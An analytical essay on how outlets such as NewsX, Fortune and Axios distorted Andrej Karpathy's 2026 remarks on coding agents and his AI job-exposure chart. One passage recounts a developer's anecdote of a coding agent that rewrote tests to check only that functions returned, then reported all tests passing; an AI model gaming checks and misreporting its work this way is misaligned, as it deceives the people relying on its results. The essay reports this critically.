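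Tuning a small model is among the easiest kinds of research to score, so his experience shows less about the rest of a researcher's work. A few thousand AI researchers also aren't typical of the world's programmers. Even so, he didn't use the Jevons paradox to reassure the researchers, although cheaper research might also lead to more of it. He described an end point where research continues with little for people to do.

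Karpathy returned to this mood near the end, when he talked about teaching. He had written microGPT, a complete small language model in 200 lines of Python. He said that agents could explain it perfectly well but could not have come up with it, and that he had tried to get one to do so. He now saw his contribution as the "few bits" that agents could not come up with, and no longer saw explaining them as his job. "The things that agents can't do is your job now", he said, adding that agents could probably do the rest better than you, or would very soon. This differs from his advice to treat AI as a tool, because it defines a person's job by what agents cannot yet do.

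### Did he hold to these views?

A month later, Stephanie Zhan, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, interviewed him on stage about many of the same topics. The interview took place at the firm's AI Ascent conference, which was held in San Francisco on 20 April, according to *AI Ascent 2026* (Sequoia Capital, 2026). Ten days later he posted *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a summary and cleaned-up transcript that he had asked an AI model to write. He said he had read it and found no glaring mistakes.

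He told the same story about December, adding that he had been on a break and had time to experiment. The code kept coming out fine, and eventually he couldn't remember when he had last corrected it. He still put people in charge of taste, judgement and oversight, and compared agents to interns. His best example was a bug in menugen, his app that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched payments to accounts by email address, so anyone who used different addresses for the two would pay and receive nothing. A test customer with the same address for both would not have revealed the bug, so avoiding it depended on someone knowing that each user needs a permanent ID.

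Karpathy is blunter about code quality in his cleaned-up transcript than he had been in March. He said the agents' code sometimes gave him "a heart attack" because it could be bloated, copy-pasted and brittle, and added, "It works, but it is gross." He had forgotten many small details of the programming libraries he used, since agents remember them, but he said he still had to understand what the code was doing underneath. He repeated a line from a tweet that had stuck with him: "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding."

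Karpathy's view of what could be automated had changed by the time he spoke at Sequoia. On the podcast, he had said the method didn't apply to work that nobody could evaluate. At Sequoia he said that almost everything could be made checkable to some extent, even writing, if a council of language models acted as judges. He said agents had poor taste in code because the labs hadn't trained for it yet, and he saw no fundamental obstacle. When Zhan asked what was automatable only from a distance, he ended his answer with "ultimately everything is automatable", according to Claude Code Best Practice's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). His own cleaned-up version omits the sentence. A third transcript of the interview marks laughter just before it, so he may have meant it partly as a joke. But nearly the same conclusion follows from what he had just said in earnest, that training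 can automate whatever a computer can check and that a computer can eventually check nearly everything.

At Sequoia he made no forecast about the number of jobs. He returned to the subject of demand on 9 June, in a post about Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, when he had worked at Anthropic for three weeks. On the podcast he had said that people inside a leading laboratory have a huge financial interest in it and feel pressure about what they should and shouldn't say, but that outsiders slowly lose touch with what is coming. He had added that he might want to join one again. His own remarks are a reason to discount his praise of the model somewhat.

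In the post, which Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that he felt his "own demand for software growing substantially". He mentioned the Jevons paradox again and listed things to ask for, including dashboards, single-use apps, a test suite ten times larger, and a private version of wandb (a commercial service for tracking machine-learning experiments) built for one project.

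This supports the first half of his March argument, at least for one unusually keen user. It doesn't support the second half, about engineers, because he was describing software he would get from a model. The private wandb might even lose a software company a customer. Global Advisors' *Quote* attributes another remark about Claude Fable 5 to him, that "it's never felt this tempting to stop looking at the code at all", although in January he had told people to watch the agents like a hawk.

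## Did he say that the coding era is over and engineers will be replaced?

Karpathy wrote in the February post that the era of typing code into an editor is over. He didn't write that coding is over, and neither the post nor his reported replies under it predict that AI agents will replace engineers. Both claims appear in the headline of *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* (Amin, 2026), NewsX's 7 March article about the post. The article itself is much more careful and contains most of the evidence that the headline is wrong.

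### The NewsX headline

The headline mentions Karpathy's years at OpenAI and Tesla, then states that he "Drops Big Warning", says "Coding Era Is Over" and "Warns Software Engineers Will Be Replaced By AI Agents".

The phrase "coding era is over" is in quotation marks, but it appears nowhere in the article. The closest match is Karpathy's sentence about typing code into an editor, which ends "that era is over". Amin quotes it correctly, more than halfway down. Someone changed "that" to "coding", which to most readers means the whole job of making software, including deciding what a program should do and finding out why it fails. Just before the quotation, Amin explains that developers now give agents tasks in plain English and review the results, so anyone who reads that far learns that people still have work to do.

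The word "replaced" occurs once in the article, in an AI developer's question about whether "a few chosen prompters" would replace teams of hundreds. The headline turns the question into a prediction and attributes it to Karpathy. Prompters are people, so the developer was asking whether companies would need far fewer engineers, but in the headline AI agents replace engineers altogether.

Amin prints Karpathy's answer directly below the question and paraphrases it fairly, as a suggestion that deep expertise may become even more valuable. This is the article's last point about jobs before a short biography, and it suggests roughly the opposite of the headline.

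None of the passages that Amin quotes is a warning. The strongest phrase is "extremely disruptive", which describes the effect Karpathy thought agents would have on "the default programming workflow", meaning how programmers work. Business Today had also used "warned" in December, when it reported him as saying that engineers slow to adapt risked being left behind. That was more justified, because Karpathy was writing about feeling behind himself. Engineers can also avoid falling behind by learning the tools, but they could do much less about the threat in the NewsX headline.

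### What the article leaves out

Amin drops both the two hedges in Karpathy's claim about December and his later caveats. Readers don't learn that Karpathy thought agents needed oversight and worked best on tasks with testable results. The article uses "autonomous" or "autonomously" four times, counting the introduction, and "oversight" once, to describe how little of it vibe coding involved in 2025. It never uses "agentic engineering", although one subheading describes the move from vibe coding to "Structured AI Workflows".

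The omitted caveat about testing matters most to a working programmer. In *9 Survival Skills for the Agentic Engineering Era*, an essay inspired by Karpathy's posts, Cho (2026) describes leaving an agent to build a command-line tool overnight. It stopped after an hour, leaving tidy files full of functions that did nothing. On the next attempt, the agent reported that all the tests passed, but it had rewritten them to check only that each function returned without an error. Cho later gave the agent a written definition of "finished" and forbade it to change existing tests. These are one developer's anecdotes, but they show what can happen without the condition Karpathy named. A reader of the NewsX article would have no reason to expect such failures.

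Amin also trims the joke of 6 March, cutting the opening "ah yes" and the sauna and replacing the smiley with three dots. What remains reads like a serious report that AGI has arrived, and NewsX uses part of it as a subheading. Amin's interpretation, that the remark suggested "a fully autonomous AI workflow", has some basis, since Karpathy was trying to get his nanochat agents to run without him. *Karpathy Thinking Partner* also draws a serious principle from the joke, "Systems Should Run Without You". But readers need to know that the remark was a joke to judge how much weight to give it.

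The February post was ten days old when Amin's article came out on Saturday 7 March. Amin writes that Karpathy "recently shared" it and calls its contents his "latest comments". The only post Amin dates is the joke, from the day before the article. Amin also says Karpathy built the camera dashboard "over the weekend". Readers would probably take that to mean 28 February and 1 March, but he built it a week earlier.

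Readers would have had trouble checking the quotations. The standard version of the NewsX page shows Karpathy's 5 March announcement about faster training for nanochat just below the paragraph about coding agents and disruption, instead of the post under discussion.

One of the quotations is doubtful. According to Amin, Karpathy wrote of the dashboard, "It was all hands-free." The published extracts from his post don't contain that sentence. It does appear in Briefly's *The guy who coined vibe coding says AI is making programming 'unrecognizable'*, a summary of a Business Insider report, but as part of the reporter's account of what Karpathy did. Briefly's summary and the NewsX article also share several quotations in the same order, and both join two sentences that are far apart in the post. Amin probably worked from Business Insider's report, or from something based on it, and mistook the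 reporter's words for Karpathy's.

If so, the same material had already produced a much better headline. Business Insider's contains one quoted word, "unrecognizable", and Karpathy did write it.

### How other outlets reported the post

Web searches for coverage of the February post turned up the six accounts in the table below, along with several copies of The Decoder's article. They are not a representative sample. They lean towards free pages in English and mix news outlets with blogs and an automated site. Search engines may also favour dramatic headlines. The table can therefore show that other people read the post differently from NewsX, but not how common the NewsX reading was. One account, gentic.news' *AI Agents Cross the Reliability Threshold* (2026), is a rewrite of The Decoder's article.

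| Report | Headline | Karpathy's closest words | Caveats kept | Mention of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, 26 February | Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work | "programming is becoming unrecognizable"; "basically work since" | Need for human direction, judgement and oversight | None |
| gentic.news, 26 February | AI Agents Cross the Reliability Threshold: Karpathy Declares Programming Fundamentally Transformed | "basically work since" | None of Karpathy's | Adds that agents change programmers' role without eliminating them |
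| gu-log, undated | Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable: Karpathy Says December 2025 Was the Turning Point | "programming is becoming unrecognizable"; "specifically this last December" | Human direction; well-specified, testable tasks | Karpathy's answer about expertise |
| Business Insider, as summarised by Briefly, undated | The guy who coined vibe coding says AI is making programming 'unrecognizable' | "programming is becoming unrecognizable" | None in the summary | Karpathy's answer about expertise |
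| Cho, 1 March | 9 Survival Skills for the Agentic Engineering Era | "agentic engineering" | Human direction; well-specified, testable tasks | Says that typing has ended and engineering hasn't |
| Amin for NewsX, 7 March | … Says 'Coding Era Is Over', Warns Software Engineers Will Be Replaced By AI Agents | "that era is over", about typing code; nothing for the second half | None, though it mentions reviewing agents' work | Prediction in the headline; a question and Karpathy's answer in the text |

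Only the NewsX headline mentions replacement. Three of the others use "unrecognizable", a word that appears in the post and is strong enough to attract readers.

The Decoder's article is less than half as long as NewsX's and gives a better idea of what Karpathy wrote. It quotes the passage about the end of typing together with the next sentence, about managing and reviewing agents, and then lists what he thought people still had to contribute, but it omits his condition about testable tasks.

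The hedges in Karpathy's claim about December were omitted more often than his other caveats. NewsX, The Decoder, gentic.news and gu-log all drop both "a number of asterisks" and "imo", while Willison (2026) keeps them by quoting the passage. gu-log even denies that Karpathy hedged. Its articles include comments from Clawd, an AI persona, who notes that Karpathy normally hedges everything, finds "Zero qualifiers" in this post, and takes the claim so seriously for that reason. But the sentence contains "imo", "a number of asterisks" and two uses of "basically". Karpathy had hedged as usual, so his style gives no extra reason to believe him. The same gu-log article later includes a passage on the limits he named.

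The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz chose the opposite emphasis in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, one of his round-ups of news about coding agents. He first presented Karpathy's example as showing that AI coding still needs things like direction, judgement and taste, and only then mentioned the change in December. This arguably overcorrected, because the change was the main point of Karpathy's post and the agent had built the dashboard without help.

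Mowshowitz also quotes people who disagreed about whether agents had recently improved. A commenter, Lewis, said that nothing had changed in two months except attention, and that capability was "the exact same". Another, Teortaxes, replied that agents had felt like a proof of concept three or four months earlier and now felt like solid junior developers. Amin reports that the post stirred debate, but the only exchange in the NewsX article is the one about jobs, so its readers wouldn't learn that anyone disputed the claim about December.

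Stark headlines about programming appeared before the NewsX article. *OpenAI’s Codex and Anthropic’s Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026), published on 13 February, twelve days before Karpathy's post, opened with the question "Is traditional coding dead?" Many developers had been asking it that week, after OpenAI and Anthropic launched new coding models. When Karpathy wrote that an era was over, his sentence was therefore easy to fit into an existing story that coding was ending.

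The Indian business magazine Outlook Business ran a headline close to NewsX's, *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future*. The article draws on Karpathy's post of 4 February, in which he proposed the term "agentic engineering", and doesn't use his later February post. It dates the earlier post 5 February, probably because of the time difference with India. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had said in Davos that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do.

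Amodei's remark gives that headline some support, but the word "might" makes the remark weaker than a prediction. Karpathy's post gives the headline very little support because it describes skilled work for people to do. The article also ends with Addy Osmani's view that AI coding raises the bar for software engineering and doesn't replace it.

### A wrong date and some doubtful quotations

The Decoder originally wrote that AI agents "barely worked before December 2026", a typing error that it later corrected to 2025. A daily.dev summary of the article dated 1 March already has the right year, but a copy of the article that Shikhil Saxena posted on Peerlist, a networking site, on 4 March still has the wrong one.

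Most readers would have mentally corrected the slip, but gentic.news repeated it. Its article of 26 February names December 2026 seven times, once in a subheading, and its introduction places the change in "late 2026". The article credits The Decoder as its source and ends with a section labelled "AI Analysis". A language model almost certainly wrote all of it, because the article also reasons from the impossible date. It says that OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for business agents launched in February 2026, appeared "just months before" the breakthrough. It also cites research from February 2026 on agents that forget their instructions, then says the improvements of December 2026 seem to have reduced the problem. The closing analysis gives the precise date as one reason Karpathy's statement is important.

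The article also puts quotation marks around words that Karpathy very probably never wrote. The clearest case is "barely worked before December 2026". Karpathy wrote "basically didn't work before December", without a year. The quotation repeats The Decoder's paraphrase, including its typo, so it must have come from there.

gentic.news also has Karpathy say that as late as autumn 2025 he "saw things very differently", but that "December changed everything". Neither phrase is in the extracts that Willison, The Decoder and gu-log published. The Decoder's article does have a sentence that begins "As late as October 2025", about his earlier doubts, and the model seems to have rewritten it in the first person and made up the rest.

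A third quotation, "the era of manual programming is over", changes Karpathy's "that era is over" by naming the era. NewsX did the same in a headline nine days later. "Manual programming" is closer to what he meant than "coding", but he didn't write either.

A change to Karpathy's wording was less obvious than the wrong date but probably misled more people. Karpathy wrote that agents "basically work". The Decoder's article said they had "become reliable", and this wording remained after the year was corrected. The daily.dev summary described agents as "reliably capable", and another rewrite of the article, from 27 February, called them "effective and reliable". gentic.news went further, claiming "unprecedented reliability". An agent basically works if it usually succeeds and someone catches the failures, but a reliable agent would need much less checking. If Karpathy had meant that agents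 were reliable, he would have had little reason to list oversight among the things that people still had to provide.

Karpathy said "December" on the podcast without naming the year, and some later accounts supplied another wrong one. The newsletter The AI Corner quotes him on how the balance between his own coding and the agents' flipped, and dates the change to December 2024, as does *The End of Coding*, a set of notes on the same episode. That date can't be right, because OpenAI had not yet released the command-line version of Codex, and Karpathy was still calling agents unhelpful on nanochat ten months later.

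This mistake is easy to believe, unlike the year 2026, and it changes the advice people take from the story. The AI Corner tells its readers that most engineers missed the turning point, and addresses those whose way of working hasn't changed "since late 2024". An engineer who believed this in March 2026 would think they were more than a year behind, when by Karpathy's account they were about three months behind.

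Cho's essay quotes Karpathy inexactly but mostly keeps his meaning. The essay also exists in Korean, and its quotations appear to have been translated from English into Korean and back. Karpathy's statement that the change had not come in the "progress as usual" way becomes a remark about "incremental progress". In his list of what agents need from people, "iteration, and hints and ideas" becomes hints and ideas "on repetitive tasks". Korean commonly uses one word for iteration and repetition, which would explain the second change. That change slightly distorts his point, since he meant going over the work again with the agent, whatever the task. But Cho's summary of the post, "What ended is the typing, not the engineering", is more accurate than the NewsX headline, which appeared above mostly exact quotations.

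### What can be said for the headline

Karpathy did write "that era is over", and he wrote it about every programmer. Some people use "coding" to mean only writing code, not designing and maintaining software, as Outlook Business does when it calls coding "an essential part of software engineering". In this sense, "coding era is over" is a tolerable paraphrase, though it still shouldn't be in quotation marks. But the NewsX headline goes straight on to the replacement of engineers, which encourages readers to take "coding" to include design and maintenance too.

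There is a stronger case for the replacement claim than the one in the article. Karpathy's answer to the developer is less comforting than it first seems, because he was talking about people "at the top tiers". He also said that vibe coders could now get somewhere, but he didn't mention the engineers in between, who are most of the profession.

A company might have five outstanding engineers and forty competent ones. With agents, the five can do much of what the forty used to do, and the sales staff can make their own simple tools without asking an engineer. Unless the company now wants far more software, many of the forty could lose their jobs. Karpathy did not rule this out in his answer.

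He also could easily have told the developer no, but he didn't. His other reply, about removing yourself as the bottleneck, leans towards automation too. Someone who read the whole exchange could reasonably come away worried about jobs.

But this is a conclusion a reader might draw, and the headline presents it as a warning from Karpathy. The difference matters because the headline uses his authority to support the claim, giving his credentials first. NewsX could have made the argument itself or quoted the developer who raised it. It could also have quoted Amodei, or Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, whose prediction about software engineers was starker than anything in Karpathy's post.

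## How were his job chart and the podcast reported?

A week after the NewsX article, Karpathy published a coloured chart of 342 US occupations, and many people took it as a list of doomed jobs. He removed it by the next morning and complained that people were putting words in his mouth. In the podcast, which came out the following Friday, he talked about jobs at some length, but Fortune and Axios focused more on his state of mind.

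### How he made the chart

Karpathy made the chart on Saturday 14 March, in about two hours, by vibe coding. The data came from the Occupational Outlook Handbook, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the duties, pay, education and expected growth of each occupation. His programs downloaded the handbook's pages, turned them into plain text and sent each description to Gemini Flash, a Google language model. The model returned a score from 0 to 10 for "AI exposure", with two or three sentences of explanation. The chart shows each occupation as a rectangle whose area is proportional to the number of people who do the job. Together the rectangles cover 143 million jobs.

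The full prompt appears in Karpathy's *US Job Market Visualizer*, the page where he later restored the chart. It includes the question "how much will AI reshape this occupation?" and a rule that any job someone can do entirely from a home office on a computer should score at least 7, even if today's AI can't handle every part of it. The examples for each level include roofers at 0 to 1, electricians at 2 to 3, registered nurses at 4 to 5, teachers at 6 to 7 and software developers at 8 to 9.

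Software developers, paralegals and graphic designers all scored 9, but these scores are hardly findings, because Karpathy used all three occupations as examples in the prompt and told the model roughly what to answer.

*An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis* (Ma, 2026) reported the main figures in Fortune that Sunday. Occupations paying more than $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying less than $35,000 averaged 3.4. Construction labourers, janitors and painters scored 1, while barbers, bartenders and nursing assistants scored 2. Fortune's headline said that the highest-paying jobs had "the worst scores", which treats a high score as bad news for the worker. The pattern is not very surprising, because the prompt gives high scores to desk work, which in the United States tends to pay better than cleaning or roofing.

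Ma gives an overall average score of 4.9, but Karpathy's original project description gives 5.3. Both figures can be right. The 4.9 is weighted by employment, so an occupation with three million workers counts three times as much as one with a million, while the 5.3 appears to count every occupation equally. The weighted average is lower because the larger occupations on Karpathy's chart tend to have lower scores. It describes the workforce better, but neither average measures the share of jobs that AI will eliminate.

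### "Wildly misinterpreted"

The chart spread quickly, and Ma wrote that many people online were predicting doom for white-collar workers. On Sunday morning Karpathy said on X that he had taken it down. He said a book he was reading had inspired the project, and he had thought others might like to explore the government data or colour it in their own ways. People had "wildly misinterpreted" it, he wrote, "which I should have anticipated even despite the readme docs" (the description that comes with a software project). Ma asked him how people had misread the chart and how to read it correctly, but he didn't respond.

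Karpathy was more specific in a follow-up post, which Tangermann quotes in his article for the technology site Futurism, *OpenAI Cofounder Deletes Controversial Analysis of Which Jobs Are Getting Steam Engined by AI*. Karpathy wrote that a language model had scored each job's exposure by how digital the job was. "This has no bearing on what actually happens to these occupations," he wrote, because that depends on demand elasticity "and a lot more". He accused people of "sensationalizing the visualization tool and putting words in my mouth".

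Tangermann prints this objection and then largely ignores it. He writes that Karpathy "got cold feet", which suggests that Karpathy still believed the alarming reading but no longer wanted to defend it. Tangermann ends the article by saying that white-collar jobs face "an existential threat", as the project "hints at", although Karpathy's objection a few paragraphs earlier was that the scores could not support such a conclusion.

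The phrase "steam engined" in Futurism's headline, the site's own joke about machines replacing workers, led to another mistake. AInauten's *OpenAI Cofounder Deletes Controversial Analysis of Which Jobs Are Getting Steam Engined by AI* (2026), an apparently automated summary, says that Karpathy's analysis used the steam engine "as a historical analogy". It also suggests that he deleted the post because of an "internal or public backlash". Karpathy had left OpenAI in 2024 and had no employer, so there could not have been an internal backlash. That error probably came from the words "OpenAI cofounder" in the headline.

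Karpathy had a good case against the predictions of doom, but his wording had encouraged them. dnet5's *AI Exposure of the US Job Market*, a copy of the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, appears to preserve the first readme, which differs a good deal from the one Karpathy published when he restored the chart.

| | First version | Restored version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Exposure of the US Job Market | US Job Market Visualizer |
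| Purpose | To analyse "how susceptible every occupation" is to AI and automation | "a development tool for exploring BLS data visually" |
| Colours | AI exposure only, from green ("safe") to red ("exposed") | A choice of expected job growth, pay, education or AI exposure |
| Warning about job losses | None | A high score "does not predict" that a job will disappear |

The chart shows software developers in red on a scale where green means "safe", so a reader could reasonably think it is about danger. The first readme explained that the scores depended heavily on how digital a job was, but it didn't mention that demand for the work might grow, which was the main point of Karpathy's objection.

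"No bearing" also goes too far. The model was prompted to consider whether AI will make each worker "so productive that fewer are needed". An occupation's employment depends on how much each worker can produce and how much work customers want, and the score covers only the first. It can therefore suggest the wrong direction for employment if demand is elastic enough, but it is still relevant. Karpathy's warning on the restored page is more accurate. He writes that developers score 9 because their work is changing so much, but that demand for software "could easily grow" as they get more done. He adds that the scores don't account for regulation or people's preference for human workers, and that "many high-exposure jobs will be reshaped, not replaced".

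### The chart's return

The chart was back by 20 March, when the developer Maguire (2026) described the restored version in *Visualising AI Job Exposure and Risk Across the UK and EU* and showed what he had built from the idea. He scored 79 British occupations, which cover about 52% of UK employment, and 77 in the European Union. He also added the change in employment from 2021 to 2024 to see whether the jobs with high scores were already shrinking.

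This was close to what Karpathy had hoped people would do with his code. Maguire praised the published prompt for being explicit about what the score did and did not measure. Yet he explained the chart to his readers with the words "Colour means risk", treating exposure as risk even though he had read the warnings.

The warnings didn't end the debate on Hacker News either. andygcook's thread *US Job Market Visualizer* drew 236 comments within about six hours. One person argued that a teacher with AI could look after more children, so schools would need fewer teachers. Another wondered what would happen to office buildings "if AI job losses materialize". A third asked whether childcare and kindergarten teachers were really exposed to AI, and a parent replied that they had attributed it to people having fewer children. These two may have been talking about different measures, since the restored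 chart can show either AI exposure or the government's growth forecast, and an occupation may look bad on one for reasons unrelated to the other. Two colour-blind readers couldn't use the chart properly because it relied on red and green.

### Is the method any good?

In his revised readme, Karpathy calls the scores "rough LLM estimates", and Tangermann advised readers to be very skeptical of them because language models generate false information. A more basic objection would apply even if the model had followed the prompt perfectly.

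The technology analyst Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, argues that scoring occupations in this way is mostly impossible. He doesn't mention Karpathy, but he criticises viral charts of this kind. His test case is accounting, which companies spent a century automating with calculating machines, mainframes and then spreadsheets. In the late 1970s, accountants were using an early spreadsheet to do month-long projects in a few days. They should have been at the top of any list of occupations exposed to computers, but their number kept rising, because cheaper analysis led people to want more of it, and often a different kind.

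His other examples are of jobs that a chart would have missed. The internet barely changed what makes a good journalist, but it ended the local monopoly on classified advertising that had paid journalists' salaries. Someone scoring occupations for exposure to smartphones in 2005 would probably not have listed taxi drivers, who later had to compete with Uber. Karpathy's model had only job descriptions to work from, and even a detailed one doesn't cover the business that pays for the job.

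The Centre for Social and Economic Progress (CSEP), an Indian think tank, was kinder. Its paper *Which Jobs are at Risk From AI?* compares the chart with academic studies of AI exposure and finds that both put writing, analysis and coding near the top and manual work near the bottom. CSEP considers the chart a transparent first look at where AI may change work, and thinks firms could use such maps to redesign tasks and plan training. But it says high exposure doesn't show whether AI will replace workers, help them or create new demand. It also objects to giving a whole occupation one score, since AI may affect some tasks much more than others.

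The scores' agreement with academic studies supports them less than it seems to, because Gemini had probably learned from text about those studies, and Karpathy's prompt had already put software developers near the top and roofers at the bottom. CSEP itself notes that language models asked for such judgements often repeat the prevailing story. Evans's answer to anyone who defends the scores as right in their general direction is that "you don't know if the exceptions are bigger than the rule". His objection applies most to people who used the chart as a forecast, and less to Karpathy's stated purpose of exploring government data, for which the AI scores were only one example.

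Even simple totals from the chart vary. CSEP puts 34.3% of employment at a score of 7 or above, while the website StrongYes puts it at about 42%, or 59.9 million jobs, a difference of nearly 11 million jobs. Neither explains its calculation, but a few large occupations on the border between 6 and 7 could explain the difference, and a language model may well score a borderline occupation differently on a second run.

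Larger organisations later attached the same kind of warning to much more elaborate work. In April, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covered 921 occupations and did not treat technical exposure as a forecast of displacement. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose handbook Karpathy had used, issued its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agency says that its categories do not separate automating a job from helping the person who does it, and that they should not be read as forecasts of employment or worker replacement.

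### "Psychosis" in Fortune

Guo asked Karpathy on the podcast what he had wanted to learn from the jobs data. He gave the explanation Ma had asked for a few days earlier, including that exposed occupations could grow or shrink. No Priors listed the impact on jobs among the episode's topics and didn't mention "psychosis" in the description.

Ma covered the episode for Fortune on 21 March. His headline said that Karpathy hadn't written a line of code in months and was in a "state of psychosis" trying to figure out what was possible. Karpathy did use those words, and the article quotes him at enough length to show that he meant a restless wish to try everything. It also describes Dobby, the agent that ran his house. Ma had reported in Fortune on 15 March that Karpathy thought people had misread his job chart, but the later article doesn't mention jobs or the chart, even though Ma had the explanation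 available.

Ma's wording is more medical than Karpathy's, referring to a "psychosis" that Karpathy has "been suffering from". McGill University describes psychosis as a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. Karpathy reported nothing like this. He said he felt nervous and distracted, but he also called the work "extremely rewarding because it works". The article also begins with a slightly inaccurate claim, that he "admitted that he's not on the forefront of the field". He was talking about keeping up with what people were doing with agents, not about his standing in AI research.

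Other outlets took the word much further. MEXC's *[New Intelligence Summary] Karpathy confesses* (2026), a Chinese article that a cryptocurrency exchange reposted in English on 23 March, describes him as "on the verge of a mental breakdown". It says that he wasn't joking and that "she" has been "raising lobsters" for 16 hours a day without eating or sleeping. "Raising lobsters" is very probably Chinese slang for running OpenClaw, whose mascot is a lobster, and "she" looks like a translation error. The article also says that someone had "diagnosed" Karpathy, but he had made the diagnosis himself, as a figure of speech.

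By May, "AI psychosis", which Karpathy had used to describe his own excitement, was also being used to criticise other people's judgement. *Week 2026-19* (vlko, 2026) reports that Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp, said several companies were in "AI psychosis", meaning that they were adopting AI so recklessly that they no longer cared about the code.

### Axios and the unused tokens

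Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains*, published on 4 April, opens with Karpathy. It reports that a growing number of developers say AI coding tools are wearing them out mentally, and compares heavy use to addiction. Three of its details about Karpathy don't match the No Priors transcripts.

Axios says that the ratio between the code Karpathy wrote and the code he gave to agents "flipped from 80/20 to 0/100 in December". Karpathy described a flip to 20/80, with the agents' share rising further since then. The 0/100 figure could be inferred from this and his remark about not typing code, but he didn't give it, and it leaves out the gradual part of the change. In an earlier *Ask HN* post, a question to other Hacker News users, jawerty had repeated a version from Reddit in which Karpathy went from writing 80% of his code to 0%. The Chinese financial site Longport kept the 20/80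 figure.

Axios also says that Karpathy "now spends 16 hours a day issuing commands to agent swarms". Guo had recalled this line from "some point" in the past, but Axios presented it as Karpathy's current routine.

The mistake about tokens is harder to notice because it includes a real quotation. According to Axios, Karpathy says he "feel[s] extremely nervous" when he has tokens left near the end of the month, and "rushes to exhaust his supply" to keep up with everyone else. On the podcast he said, "I need to be at the forefront or I feel extremely nervous". He made a milder remark about tokens several minutes later: "I feel nervous when I have subscription left over." He did not mention the end of the month, and the closest he came to rushing was trying to switch agents when one ran out of tokens.

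Axios correctly reported that unused tokens made Karpathy nervous, but it moved the word "extremely" to that remark from the one about missing good ideas. Missing good ideas was his greater worry, and it is a common one in a fast-moving field. In Axios's version, he worries most about leaving part of a monthly allowance unused, which makes him look more like someone with a compulsion. That fits the rest of the story, in which another developer compares agents to slot machines.

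The comparison with addiction had some basis in the interview. One speaker calls getting better with agents "very addictive". The smoother transcript attributes the line to Guo, but it mixes up the speakers elsewhere, so Karpathy may have said it.

In South Korea, Digital Today reporter Hwang credited Axios and repeated its errors on all three details. His article has Karpathy himself saying that he spends 16 hours a day commanding agents, that the ratio went to 0 to 100, and that leftover tokens make him "extremely anxious". Hwang was summarising the Axios story, though readers who saw the claims in both places might think that two reporters had confirmed them.

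Some reports treated the same remark as a business story. Briefly's *Andrej Karpathy says he feels 'nervous'*, a digest of another outlet's report, has the right adjective in its headline. But it runs his words together with a sentence saying that his typing speed is no longer the constraint. That sentence isn't in the transcript and reads like the reporter's summary. Particle.news' *Karpathy's 'Token Anxiety' Signals Tokens Are Becoming a Workplace Budget* pairs him with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who expected some employees earning about $500,000 to use roughly $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that process those tokens, so Huang has an obvious interest in a large number. Still, this report raises the question of what agents cost and who will pay, which the stories about Karpathy's nerves did not.

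### Strain and job loss

NewsX's headline and the Axios story imply nearly opposite things about programmers. In the headline, agents do the work and companies no longer need engineers. In the Axios story, the job still needs developers, and it can exhaust them because they have to instruct several agents, check the results and keep switching between them.

The job-loss story could still be right, since a company with one tired developer and ten agents may cut the rest of the team. Much depends on the demand for software, which Karpathy discussed on the podcast. Fortune and Axios didn't report what he said about it, and NewsX didn't mention demand.

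The stories about strain reported that Karpathy could hardly stop using the agents, but they also left out that the agents often frustrated him and that he thought people could push them too far. He was an unusual example of an overworked programmer, because he worked for himself, chose his own projects and was free to stop when he liked. An employee whose manager treats token use as a sign of productivity is under a different kind of pressure. Axios mentions that companies do this but doesn't distinguish it from Karpathy's situation.

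In the podcast, Karpathy also said that researchers at the AI laboratories were "automating themselves away". This remark suited a headline about job losses better than anything in his February post, but neither Fortune's article on the podcast nor the Axios story mentioned it.

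## Why do headlines differ from articles, and does it matter?

A headline writer has to fit a story into a few words and get people to open it, so the qualifications that keep an article accurate are easily lost. This matters because many people see only the headline, and experiments suggest that a misleading one can affect even those who read the whole article. The research can explain how a headline like NewsX's might mislead people, but not why NewsX chose it or how many people it misled, since no study has measured readers of the Karpathy stories.

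### From a remark to a forecast

A cautious remark about one person's work can become a forecast about a whole profession in four small steps. Suppose a translator tells an interviewer, "I think I've mostly stopped translating contracts by hand since June." The interviewer asks whether software will replace translators, and she answers that good ones may become more valuable. Her remark could then change as follows:

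1. The hedges disappear: "I've stopped translating contracts by hand since June."
2. "I" becomes the profession: "Translators have stopped translating contracts by hand."
3. The description becomes a warning: "Translator warns that the days of translating by hand are over."
4. The interviewer's words become hers: "Translator warns that software will replace translators."

Each version is close to the one before, so an editor who compares only those two may not see much wrong. The most damaging change is attributing the interviewer's words to the translator, which turns a sentence about how translators work into one about whether anyone will employ them.

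Nobody has tested these steps as a sequence. In the Karpathy coverage, various outlets dropped his hedges, added a warning or attributed someone else's words to him, but Karpathy himself had already moved from talking about his own work to talking about the whole profession.

### Space and clicks

Lack of space explains some of these changes. According to *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), framing is often most concentrated in headlines because editors have to compress the story, and newsrooms now also use language models to write them. Upworthy, a website famous for its clickable headlines, has defended them by saying that 90 characters can't hold every detail. That justifies leaving out "there are a number of asterisks", but it's a weak excuse for using the wrong word. "Typing code" is only one word longer than "coding", and NewsX had room to mention Karpathy's years at OpenAI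 and Tesla.

Upworthy also supplied the best evidence on clicks. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site then showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, each comparing about four headlines. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the news.

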